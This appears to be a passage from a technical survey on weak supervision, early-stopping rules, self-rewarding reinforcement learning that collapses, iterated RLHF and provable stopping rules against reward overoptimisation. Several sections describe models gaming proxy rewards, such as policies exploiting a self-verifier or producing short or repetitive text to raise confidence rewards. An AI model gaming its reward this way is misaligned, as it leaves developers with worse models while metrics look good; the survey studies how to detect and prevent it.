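Burns and colleagues also tested how much the type of error matters. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly. The student ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on true labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, it became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student was about as accurate as the original labels, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

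The type of label error also affected training, even when the error rate was the same. With a weak model's errors, the student often improved and then got worse. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn, it overfitted much sooner. With random errors, it often improved throughout training. The number of training steps chosen using one supervisor may therefore be wrong for another that is just as accurate.

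The worst case is a student that can easily imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues created this case by writing the supervisor's answer into each question. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting what a human would say, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's.

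### When the student has to stop early

One theoretical reason stopping early can help is that gradient training learns some patterns much faster than others. If the supervisor's errors are much slower to learn than what it got right, there is a period when the student has learned what was right but not yet the errors.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a student trained on a weaker supervisor's predictions. Both are simple networks in which only the last layer learns. The supervisor is narrow and trained as well as its size allows, while the student is infinitely wide. The student's squared error is the sum of a bias, which falls during training, and a variance, which rises. Without early stopping, the student eventually reproduces the supervisor's predictions.

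An invented case with two patterns shows the effect. The target is a single pattern of size 1. The supervisor's prediction contains 0.9 of it, plus a spurious pattern of size 0.3, so its squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$. The student learns the spurious pattern a hundred times more slowly. At time $t$ its error is

$$\big[1 - 0.9(1 - e^{-t})\big]^2 + \big[0.3(1 - e^{-t/100})\big]^2.$$

| Training time | Student's squared error |
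| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |

Stopping anywhere between 7 and 20 makes the student's error about a tenth of the supervisor's, so the exact time hardly matters. But no stopping time brings the error below 0.01, the square of the supervisor's error, because the supervisor left out a tenth of the target and the student has no other source for it. Oliveira and Paquette derive the same limit for their networks and show that a well-chosen stopping time can get within a constant factor of it for some targets. Other targets combine patterns that the student learns at very different speeds, so a time that suits one pattern is wrong for another, and the improvement can be smaller. Their results are for formulas that approximate the networks' errors and closely match their simulations.

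In that theory the student trains on unlimited data, which is why its training must stop early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student trained on a finite number of examples. The images contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The supervisor learns only the easy signals and guesses when an image has none. The student can still learn the hard signals from images that contain both kinds, because the supervisor labels those correctly.

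How the student should train depends on the amount of data. When data are scarce, but not too scarce, the student can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still beat its supervisor, so stopping early isn't strictly necessary. When data are abundant, the student goes through an early phase in which it predicts the true label of every training image, even those the supervisor mislabelled. Oh and colleagues prove that this phase exists, but their evidence that further training undoes the benefit is only experimental.

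In the simulation, the supervisor labelled 85% of test images correctly. With 75 training images, the student was no more accurate than the supervisor. With 2,000, it was more accurate even after fitting all the supervisor's labels. With 20,000, it became almost perfect during training and then got worse. At its best, its predictions matched about as many training labels as the supervisor had got right, as expected of a nearly perfect student.

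A test on altered pictures of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. After 300 epochs, the student's lead over its supervisor was 2.4 points with 1,000 labels but 0.7 with 2,500. Results varied by a point or more between the five runs, so the decline may not be real. If it is, collecting more labels from a weak supervisor makes the choice of checkpoint more important.

### Label Wave

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes a stopping rule, Label Wave, that uses neither true labels nor a validation set. It tracks how often the model's predictions for the training examples change.

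After each epoch $t$, the model predicts a class $\hat{y}_i^t$ for every training example $i$. The rule counts the predictions that differ from those of the previous epoch,

$$PC_t = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^t \neq \hat{y}_i^{t-1}\big],$$

and averages the count over the last $k$ epochs to smooth it. Whenever the average reaches a new low, the rule saves the model. When a set number of epochs have passed without a new low, training ends and the developer keeps the saved model. Here is an invented run with $k = 2$ and a patience of two epochs:

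| Epoch | Changed predictions | Average of the last two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9,000 | – |
| 3 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| 5 | 5,600 | 5,800 |
| 6 | 6,200 | 5,900 |
| 7 | 6,800 | 6,500 |

Training ends after epoch 7, and the developer keeps the model from epoch 5.

The rule relies on a pattern that Yuan and colleagues found in their training runs. The network first learns simple patterns, and its predictions settle. Then it begins to fit the mislabelled examples, which also disturbs its predictions on correctly labelled ones, so its predictions change more often. Much later, once it has memorised most labels, the number of changes falls again. The rule therefore has to stop training at the first low point, because a later and lower one may only indicate memorisation.

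They tested the rule mostly on image classification, with 10% to 80% of labels wrong. The errors were either random, dependent on the image, or real mistakes by human annotators. In their main comparison, the chosen model was between 0.1 and 0.9 points less accurate than the best one in the run. (These gaps can't be exact. In two settings the chosen model scores higher than the supposed maximum, which is impossible within a single run.)

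Label Wave also gave higher accuracy than validation on held-out noisy labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 81.6% with 40% random label noise, compared with 78.9% when a fifth of the data was held out for validation. Most of this advantage seems to come from the extra training data, because Label Wave reached 79.4% when its training set also lacked that fifth. If the two experiments otherwise used the same settings, as the descriptions suggest, better stopping added about half a percentage point and the extra data just over two.

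The rule doesn't work when there is little or no label noise, because the unstable stage may never occur. Yuan and colleagues point out that early stopping may then be unnecessary. A weak supervisor's labels are a harder case, and their tests did not include labels produced by a smaller model. If the student can learn the supervisor's errors as smoothly as any other pattern, its predictions may never become unstable, and the rule would not stop training. Burns and colleagues saw a decline within a single epoch, so detecting it would also require counting prediction changes more often, for instance on a fixed sample of examples every few hundred steps.

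Other signals that need no held-out labels have similar limits. Chang and colleagues tested agreement between checkpoints, which fails once most checkpoints have learned the supervisor's errors. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) selects checkpoints of image models using a gradient from the final classification layer. Its results, which it describes as preliminary, do not concern weak supervisors.

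### Better labels instead of better stopping

Some recent methods remove doubtful labels before training, so that the student has fewer errors to copy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) keeps only questions that the weak model answers consistently. The student trained on these then labels the discarded questions, and a similar filter removes its uncertain answers. The remaining labels are more accurate, but the filter can miss errors that the supervisor makes consistently. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

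Lang and colleagues instead ask when the student needs a supervisor at all. They train the student to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. Where it probably does, it learns from its own answer, and elsewhere from the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and the same 14-billion-parameter student, the PGR was as follows:

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
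| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ (science) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 21% | 27% | 35% |

The confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor on BoolQ, so its success in the OpenAI experiments doesn't extend to every task. All these students trained for a fixed two epochs, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better choice of stopping point would have helped. The method also needs true labels from other datasets to teach the student to recognise when it knows an answer.

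### A few true labels

No rule that uses only the questions, the supervisor's labels and the checkpoints' predictions can pick the better checkpoint in every case. If the supervisor in the earlier example had always been right, the true accuracies would be 80% for A and 92% for B, and B would be the better choice. A developer without true labels would see the same data in this case and the earlier one.

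Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a similar result about choosing among weak supervisors. They construct two situations with the same unlabelled data and weak labels. A student trained by one of the supervisors does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data reveals which situation is the real one. They also show that a few true labels can settle this, and that the number needed depends on what the weak labels leave undetermined rather than on the size of the student's representation.

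The same idea can reduce the number of true labels needed to select a checkpoint. Suppose A and B share as many correct answers as their accuracies allow. They then disagree on 12% of items, and A is right on two thirds of those. True labels for 36 of the disputed items would favour A about 97% of the time. The developer would need to label about 300 randomly chosen items to get as many disputed ones. Comparing the two checkpoints' predictions identifies the disputed items without any labels.

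## Rewards the model gives itself, and repeated rounds of training

A policy can also label its own training data. In majority voting, the policy answers each question several times, and every attempt that reaches the most common answer receives a reward of 1. Other methods reward the policy for confidence, which means assigning high probabilities to the tokens it produces. Both kinds need only questions, which are much easier to collect than trusted answers. But the reward depends on the policy itself, so a policy that always gives the same wrong answer receives the maximum reward.

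### How a vote sharpens an answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what one update does. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of a penalty on moving away from the current policy. The policy with the best penalised reward gives that answer with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda} + (1-p)}.$$

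The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$ and shrinks all other answers in proportion. (A real gradient step covers only part of this distance.) With $\lambda = 1.44$ the factor is 2. Suppose the most common answer to a question is wrong, and the correct one comes a close second:

| Updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
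| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

If the 40% answer had been correct, the same four updates would have raised accuracy on this question from 40% to 91%. The arithmetic is the same either way because the formula does not include correctness.

He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and its probability rises at every step, the probability converges to 1. This also requires the increases to stay large enough, because a rising sequence can level off below 1. They tested this by training a 1.7B model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 problems, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong and only became more probable. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

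Sharpening explains why accuracy rises at first, but not why it later falls, often far below where it started. Suppose a single attempt is right 45% of the time, but the most common answer is right on 60% of questions. Full sharpening would raise accuracy from 45% to 60%, where it should level off.

### Five rewards that rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. With majority voting, the model at first did as well as one trained on the true answers, or better. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They compared five self-generated rewards, each with its own tuned settings:

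| Reward | What earns it | How training went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |

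The probability reward favours short answers because each additional token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but encourages repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would again select one of the last, which are among the worst in such a run. Measuring the reward on new questions would not help, because a policy that gives the same answer to every question would also give matching answers to those.

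He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per question. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. They then combined the most stable choices in one long run, which still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four epochs. They conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind.

*RESTRAIN* (2025) adds penalties to the labels and prompts to make training less dependent on unreliable votes. A 4B model trained this way averaged 51.0%, compared with 51.4% for training on true answers, and it avoided the sudden collapse seen with other label-free methods. This shows that a better design can delay the collapse past the end of a normal run, but not that training could continue indefinitely.

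The amount of data also matters and, unusually, more of it makes collapse more likely. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while those with 512 or more consistently ended with the reward rising and accuracy falling. In repeats with three random seeds, every run on 512 problems collapsed and none on 32 did. The policy trained on 32 problems had moved only 0.057 nats from the starting model, about half as far as the one trained on 512. Both distances are small, so a KL budget would have to be set very precisely to stop the second run but not the first.

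Training on a small dataset could improve accuracy even when the majority votes were wrong. In one run, almost all of the 32 initial majority answers were incorrect, and after 100 steps none matched the true answer, yet accuracy on the competition problems had improved. A developer can therefore limit the risk by training the model on few questions, such as only those it has to answer. He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy rose and stayed up.

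### Why collapse spreads from question to question

The sharpening formula treats each question separately, so it cannot explain why a larger set of questions should be more dangerous. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the greater danger to parameters that affect all questions at once. Such a parameter might encode a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

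In Ding's simplest model, each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to question $i$ are $z_i = u_i + \gamma v$. The parameter $u_i$ affects only that question, $v$ affects all of them, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the shared effect. With votes among three attempts, the average update to a question with probability $p$ is proportional to $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which pushes $p$ towards whichever answer is ahead. Training then changes the log-odds at a rate proportional to

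$$\frac{F(z_i)}{N} + \gamma^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average of $F$ over all questions. The first term is ordinary sharpening. It is divided by $N$ because each question receives only its share of the training. The second term does not shrink with $N$, because every question pushes on $v$.

If half the questions lean each way, the pushes on $v$ cancel. But sampling noise always leaves a small imbalance, which grows while the questions are undecided (with three attempts, while $p$ is between about 0.21 and 0.79) and shrinks once they have settled. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow and push every question to the same answer.

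Ding's simulations put the critical number of questions near

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\gamma^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)},$$

where $F_0$ is the value of $F$ at the start and $F^* = 0.096$ is its maximum. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a starting probability of 62%, $F_0$ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 510 questions. The simulated figure was 536. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the number to about a quarter.

To test the mechanism in a real network, Ding trained a small Transformer to say which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum, first briefly on true labels and then on majority votes. Training never collapsed when the network's design removed the shared direction, and adding it back caused collapse. The theory was much less useful for predicting collapse in advance. Predictions based on the network before the training on votes were right in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicted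 collapse. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

This suggests a stopping rule that needs no labels, in which training ends when the policy's answers to different questions become too alike. Ding's last experiment shows how that rule could fail. A bonus for keeping the pooled answers balanced prevented the network from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers looked varied enough but followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

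### When wrong votes still help

A shared direction can also help the developer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong vote therefore does little harm, but many can do harm if their errors point the same way.

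Errors that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel. In a batch of 256 questions, errors of size 1 in unrelated directions add up to about 16, while useful signals of size 1 in a common direction add up to 256. The earlier section on weak supervisors described the same contrast between random and learnable label errors, and Wilson and colleagues measured it in the gradients. They computed the cosine between the expected update under a given reward and the expected update under the true labels, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random gave 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1). Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length gave 0.29. At about 30%, the length rule gave −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. Majority voting gave 1.00, and was within error of 1 on all five models tested.

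The runs behind this result lasted only 20 steps, so it covers only the initial rise, not the later fall. Even in that time, training on true labels did better than training on votes. On MATH-500, the most common of 64 answers was correct on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes, and 84.5% after training on true labels. The errors at different steps were also slightly related. The average cosine between them was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and they accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict.

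The two October papers can therefore both be right. Early in training, the errors are nearly independent and cancel out, but a small common component remains. Ding's theory describes how such a component could grow if training continues on many undecided questions. Tracking the error directions in one language model from the rise to the collapse would test this, but nobody has done so yet.

### The model collapse step

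He and colleagues measure when the collapse happens. They train a model on majority votes and record the "model collapse step", the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those the true answers would have given. A model whose confident answers are mostly right should collapse later and also gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels.

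With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, their seven models lasted 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer gained more from training on true labels, and the collapse step predicted this gain at least as well as pass@k did. Measuring the collapse step took 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training. Seven models provide less evidence here than their number suggests, because three collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted over 100. A signal that only separated these two groups would already look like a good predictor.

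The collapse step is meant for choosing which model to start from. It would make a poor stopping rule because the policy is already ruined by the time reward accuracy falls below 1%. He and colleagues also say the measure requires no true labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the votes with the true answers.

If a developer measured the collapse step on a labelled dataset and set a budget well below it for an unlabelled one, that budget would transfer no better than the step budgets discussed earlier. The collapse step depends on the mini-batch size and the number of attempts per question, and training on a small dataset may never collapse. The majority-vote reward cannot replace the missing labels either, because it also approached 1 in the run on 32 problems, which did not collapse.

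A small number of true labels would help more. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes and found that the votes became less accurate before performance dropped sharply. A developer could therefore check a sample of votes against true labels at intervals and stop training when their accuracy starts to fall. When Wang and colleagues left the wrong votes out of training, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the collapse. Leaving out every wrong vote requires knowing every true answer, so for practical use they obtain labels for only 20% of the questions, choosing those where a correction should change the update most. This performed better than plain majority voting and came much closer to training on true labels. However, they define the goal as the performance of the best checkpoint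 in the run, which is oracle selection, so a developer would still need a way to find that checkpoint.

Another remedy is to reward something that is easier to check than to produce. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had the model verify its own solutions. Its verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the verifier, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one, so this result may not carry over to tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

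### Fresh reward models in several rounds

In iterated training from human feedback, developers try to keep the reward model reliable as the policy changes. They collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them, and continue training the policy with the new reward model.

Gao and colleagues extended their law for reinforcement learning to this case. They assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ covered in successive rounds add up. If $k$ rounds cover a total distance $d$ in equal parts, each contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

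$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

The best total distance follows from setting the slope to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_k^* = k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right) = k\,d_1^*.$$

With $k$ rounds, the best total distance and the peak gain, $\beta d_k^*$, are both $k$ times their single-round values. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL budget grows by a factor of $k^2$. Each round should stop at the same distance as a single round would, so under these assumptions a developer who has calibrated the distance once can reuse it in every round.

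New reward models increase the gain even if the total distance stays the same. Splitting the best single-round distance $d_1^*$ into $k$ rounds gives a gain of $\beta d_1^*(1 + \ln k)$, so four rounds give 2.4 times the gain of one.

These figures can't hold for large $k$, because they imply unlimited improvement from enough rounds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the law to fail when the distance per round becomes very small. A constant $\alpha$ also looks doubtful, since a policy that has already improved a lot has less left to gain.

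Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF. They trained a 410M-parameter policy against reward models of 70M or 160M parameters. A 7B reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and ran for 6,000 steps. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the gold reward at a given distance rose. But most of the improvement came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

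The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original model every round. Because of the restarts, the distances don't add up across rounds, so the $k$-fold distance in the formula does not explain the method's success. The later reward models were better, which corresponds to a smaller $\beta$ in the law.

The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, and this design performed worst. It overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average gold reward in the third and fourth rounds did not exceed zero. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's first and last weights worked better, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

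This result doesn't refute the formula, because every round ran its full 6,000 steps instead of stopping at the best distance. But the formula leaves out the damage that one round can pass to the next. Under the formula, a round that goes too far only loses some of its gain and the next one proceeds as usual, whereas in the experiment the next round started from a damaged policy. Choosing the right checkpoint therefore matters more in a chain of rounds than in a single run, unless the developer restarts from the original model.

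### Ten rounds of code training

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) applied a simple stopping rule to such a chain. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3B and 7B parameters to solve programming problems, using REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for this purpose. The reward was 1 if the program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. In a single long run, the 7B model's score rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

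Lin then trained for 20 more steps from checkpoints saved during that run. The model ended at 81% when it started from step 50, at the peak, and at 0% when it started from step 150, after the collapse. As in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, further training did not repair a damaged policy.

The main experiments chained ten rounds of up to 20 steps. In plain training, each round starts from the last checkpoint of the one before. The stopping rule instead carries forward the checkpoint with the highest score and sets the length of the next round to

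$$\text{next budget} = \min\big(20,\ \max(8,\ \text{peak step} + 3)\big).$$

If a round peaks at step 9, the next one lasts 12 steps, and the three extra steps allow the peak to come a little later than last time. If a round peaks at step 2, the next still lasts 8 steps.

Lin also tested a memory method, which compares each round's final score with its peak and then decides whether to reuse, shorten or reject the training recipe. A third alternative replaces REINFORCE with GRPO. The average scores at the end of the tenth round were:

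| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with the stopping rule | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| REINFORCE with the memory method | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with the stopping rule | – | 17.0% |

At 7B the stopping rule nearly doubled the final score, but the evidence is weak. It comes from three chains with the rule (95% interval 14.1 to 28.0) and five without (5.2 to 18.3), and the intervals overlap. Just changing the algorithm did almost as well. At 3B the rule beat plain training by a smaller margin and scored below the memory method. Lin attributes this to the small model's step-by-step scores being too noisy to show where the peak was.

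The untrained 7B model scored 25.0% on held-out problems, more than any of these methods achieved after ten rounds. If the scores are comparable, leaving the model untrained was the best choice. Results looked different on another held-out set, where the 7B model scored 41.5% after five plain rounds, compared with only 12.3% on the first set. The conclusion may therefore depend heavily on the problems used.

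It is also unclear which part of the rule helped. When the peak checkpoint was carried forward but the budget was unchanged, the only ten-round chain run this way ended at 25.9%, while chains of three rounds ended at 0.4%. A KL penalty did not work as a substitute for the rule. In a separate trial with 50-step rounds, the second and third rounds ended at 10% and 8% with the penalty and at 75% and 22% without it. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each round to the degraded model from the previous round.

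### What hindsight would have chosen

Lin also reports a hindsight oracle, the highest score at any step in any round of a chain. At 7B, it averages 37.8% for plain training, a selection gap of 26.0 points, and 49.0% with the stopping rule, a gap of 26.8 points. The rule led to better checkpoints, but the final checkpoint was still about as far below the best one. Some of each gap is luck, as with any peak score.

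A simulated rule came much closer, reaching 34.2% on the records of the plain chains. It stops a round after three consecutive falls of more than 2 points each and takes the best score up to then. The 34.2% is the peak score itself, so it includes any luck in that measurement, and the simulation did not continue training from the checkpoint it picked.

Part of the remaining gap arises because Lin's stopping rule starts each new round from the previous round's peak checkpoint, but the reported score is that of the last checkpoint in the tenth and final round. In one chain that combined the rule with GRPO, the final round peaked at 35% and ended at 0%, which pulled the method's average down to 17.0%. A developer who saved every checkpoint could have kept the one from the peak.

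Such a late collapse is hard to stop in time. In the plain 7B chains, a single step accounted for 78% of the fall from peak to end on average, and that step typically came near the end of the round. A rule that waits for several falls before stopping will usually act after the collapse, although this wastes only computing time if the earlier checkpoints still exist.

The reward in these experiments came from running the programs, so the training score fell when the policy got worse, and the developer could find the peak from a record of that score. In a majority-vote run, the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. A developer following Lin's rule would then place the peak of every round at or near its last step, carry forward the most damaged checkpoint, and give the next round the full 20 steps.

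## What a rule fixed in advance can guarantee

A rule based only on a majority-vote reward cannot find the peak in accuracy, and other proxies have the same problem. Suppose that the proxy follows exactly the same path in two possible worlds, and only the test signal differs:

| | Test signal after stopping early | Test signal after training to the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
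| World B | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A deterministic rule that uses only the proxy must pick the same checkpoint in both worlds. Stopping early leaves a selection gap of 0.4 in world B, and training to the end leaves the same gap in world A. Choosing between them with a fair coin makes the expected gap 0.2 in both worlds, and any other probability would make it larger in one of them, but each run still ends with a gap of 0 or 0.4. Adding more proxies helps only if they behave differently in the two worlds.

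Stopping early at least prevents overoptimisation in both worlds. But there could also be a world C, in which the test signal falls from the first step. If world C is possible, any training could make the model worse, so only keeping the starting model guarantees no loss on the test signal. Any guarantee that allows training therefore needs an assumption about how the proxy relates to the test signal.

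Some plausible assumptions are too weak to support a guarantee. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. This holds in both World A and World B. Knowing the proxy's largest error is not enough either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares two proxies that each overstate the true reward by at most 0.9. The true reward starts at 0.31. Under one proxy it rises to about 0.67 before falling, while under the other it falls from the start.

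*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy does worse than today's baseline unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. With a suitable proxy and sufficiently limited capabilities, the agent beats the baseline. So a safe limit on capability can exist, but developers cannot work out from the proof where it is.

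### Rewards within a known angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger assumption and derive a stopping rule from it. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ records how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

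The expected reward is then a dot product, $J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$. Geometrically, each policy is a point, and each reward is a direction in which expected reward increases. The possible points fill a convex shape with flat sides. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the true reward and the proxy, after removing any component of either that cannot affect comparisons between policies. If $\theta$ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

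An invented chatbot that answers a single prompt shows how overoptimisation arises. It has three possible answers, and its occupancy measure is just the probability of each:

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 |

The policy starts by giving each of the three answers with probability one third. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to make nonsense less likely and both other answers more likely, with the confident answer's probability rising twice as fast as the careful one's. When the probability of nonsense reaches zero, the policy gives the confident answer 56% of the time and the careful one 44%, and the true reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.89.

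At this point the policy has reached a side of the shape and has to turn. It can still raise the proxy from 0.91 to 1.0 by replacing careful answers with confident ones, but the true reward falls to 0.8. Before the turn, both rewards had to rise because the angle between them is only 22°.

### When a move is safe

Let $d$ be the difference between the occupancy measures of two successive policies, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between $d$ and the proxy. The move is safe for every true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy exactly when

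$$\cos\alpha \ge \sin\theta.$$

The proof for $\theta$ up to 90° uses the fact that a reward within $\theta$ of the proxy makes an angle of at most $\alpha + \theta$ with the move $d$. If $\alpha + \theta \le 90°$, the dot product of that reward and $d$ cannot be negative, so the reward does not fall. If $\alpha + \theta > 90°$, tilting the proxy away from the move by $\theta$ or less can give a reward at more than 90° to the move. This reward is still a possible true reward, and it falls. The condition $\alpha + \theta \le 90°$ is equivalent to $\cos\alpha \ge \sin\theta$.

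A developer can calculate the cosine without the true reward. It is the proxy gain per unit of distance, divided by the length of the proxy vector:

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\rVert\ \lVert R_1\rVert},$$

where $R_1$ is the proxy without its irrelevant component. The stopping rule keeps $\pi_i$ as soon as the cosine of the next move is below $\sin\theta$. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality reversed, so an implementation should follow the paper's Corollary 1 instead.)

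With $\theta = 30°$, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the run makes three moves of length 1, and that the true reward also has length 1:

| Cosine | Angle to the proxy | Lowest possible change in true reward | Highest possible change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 26° | +0.56 | +1.00 |
| 0.70 | 46° | +0.25 | +0.96 |
| 0.45 | 63° | −0.06 | +0.84 |

The rule accepts two moves and stops before the one with a cosine of 0.45. It avoids a possible loss of 0.06 but gives up a possible gain of 0.84.

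Karwowski and colleagues state that the rule is optimal in the worst case: if the cosines fall throughout the run, the policy it keeps has the highest guaranteed true reward of all policies in the run. This is slightly too strong. If a run has moved a distance $a$ along the proxy and $b$ at right angles to it, the guaranteed gain since the start is

$$a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta.$$

In the example, if all three moves turn away from the proxy in the same direction, the guaranteed gain is 0.81 after two moves and 0.75 after three, so stopping after two is right. But if the last move turns in a new direction, at right angles to the earlier turns, the guaranteed gain after three moves is 1.05. Some possible true reward still falls during that move, but it gained enough earlier that its total gain is still at least 1.05. The rule therefore finds the last point before any possible true reward could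 fall, which may not have the highest guaranteed gain. A developer who wants the highest guaranteed gain can compute the formula for every saved checkpoint. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective from the same trade-off.

The guarantee holds whether or not the cosines keep falling. If they rise again later, the rule may stop too early, but no possible true reward will have fallen before it stops. But if the developer's value of $\theta$ is too small, the run can overoptimise as badly as one with no rule.

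### What the guarantee costs

To measure how often overoptimisation occurs, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at different angles from the true reward. They computed a policy at each of 27 levels of optimisation rather than saving checkpoints. The final true reward was below its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and proxies at larger angles tended to cause larger drops.

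With the stopping rule, no case had a drop. The rule's implementation failed numerically in 320 cases, which are excluded from the figures on lost reward. This result confirms the theorem more than it tests the rule's practical value, because the experimenters had both rewards and could calculate the angle.

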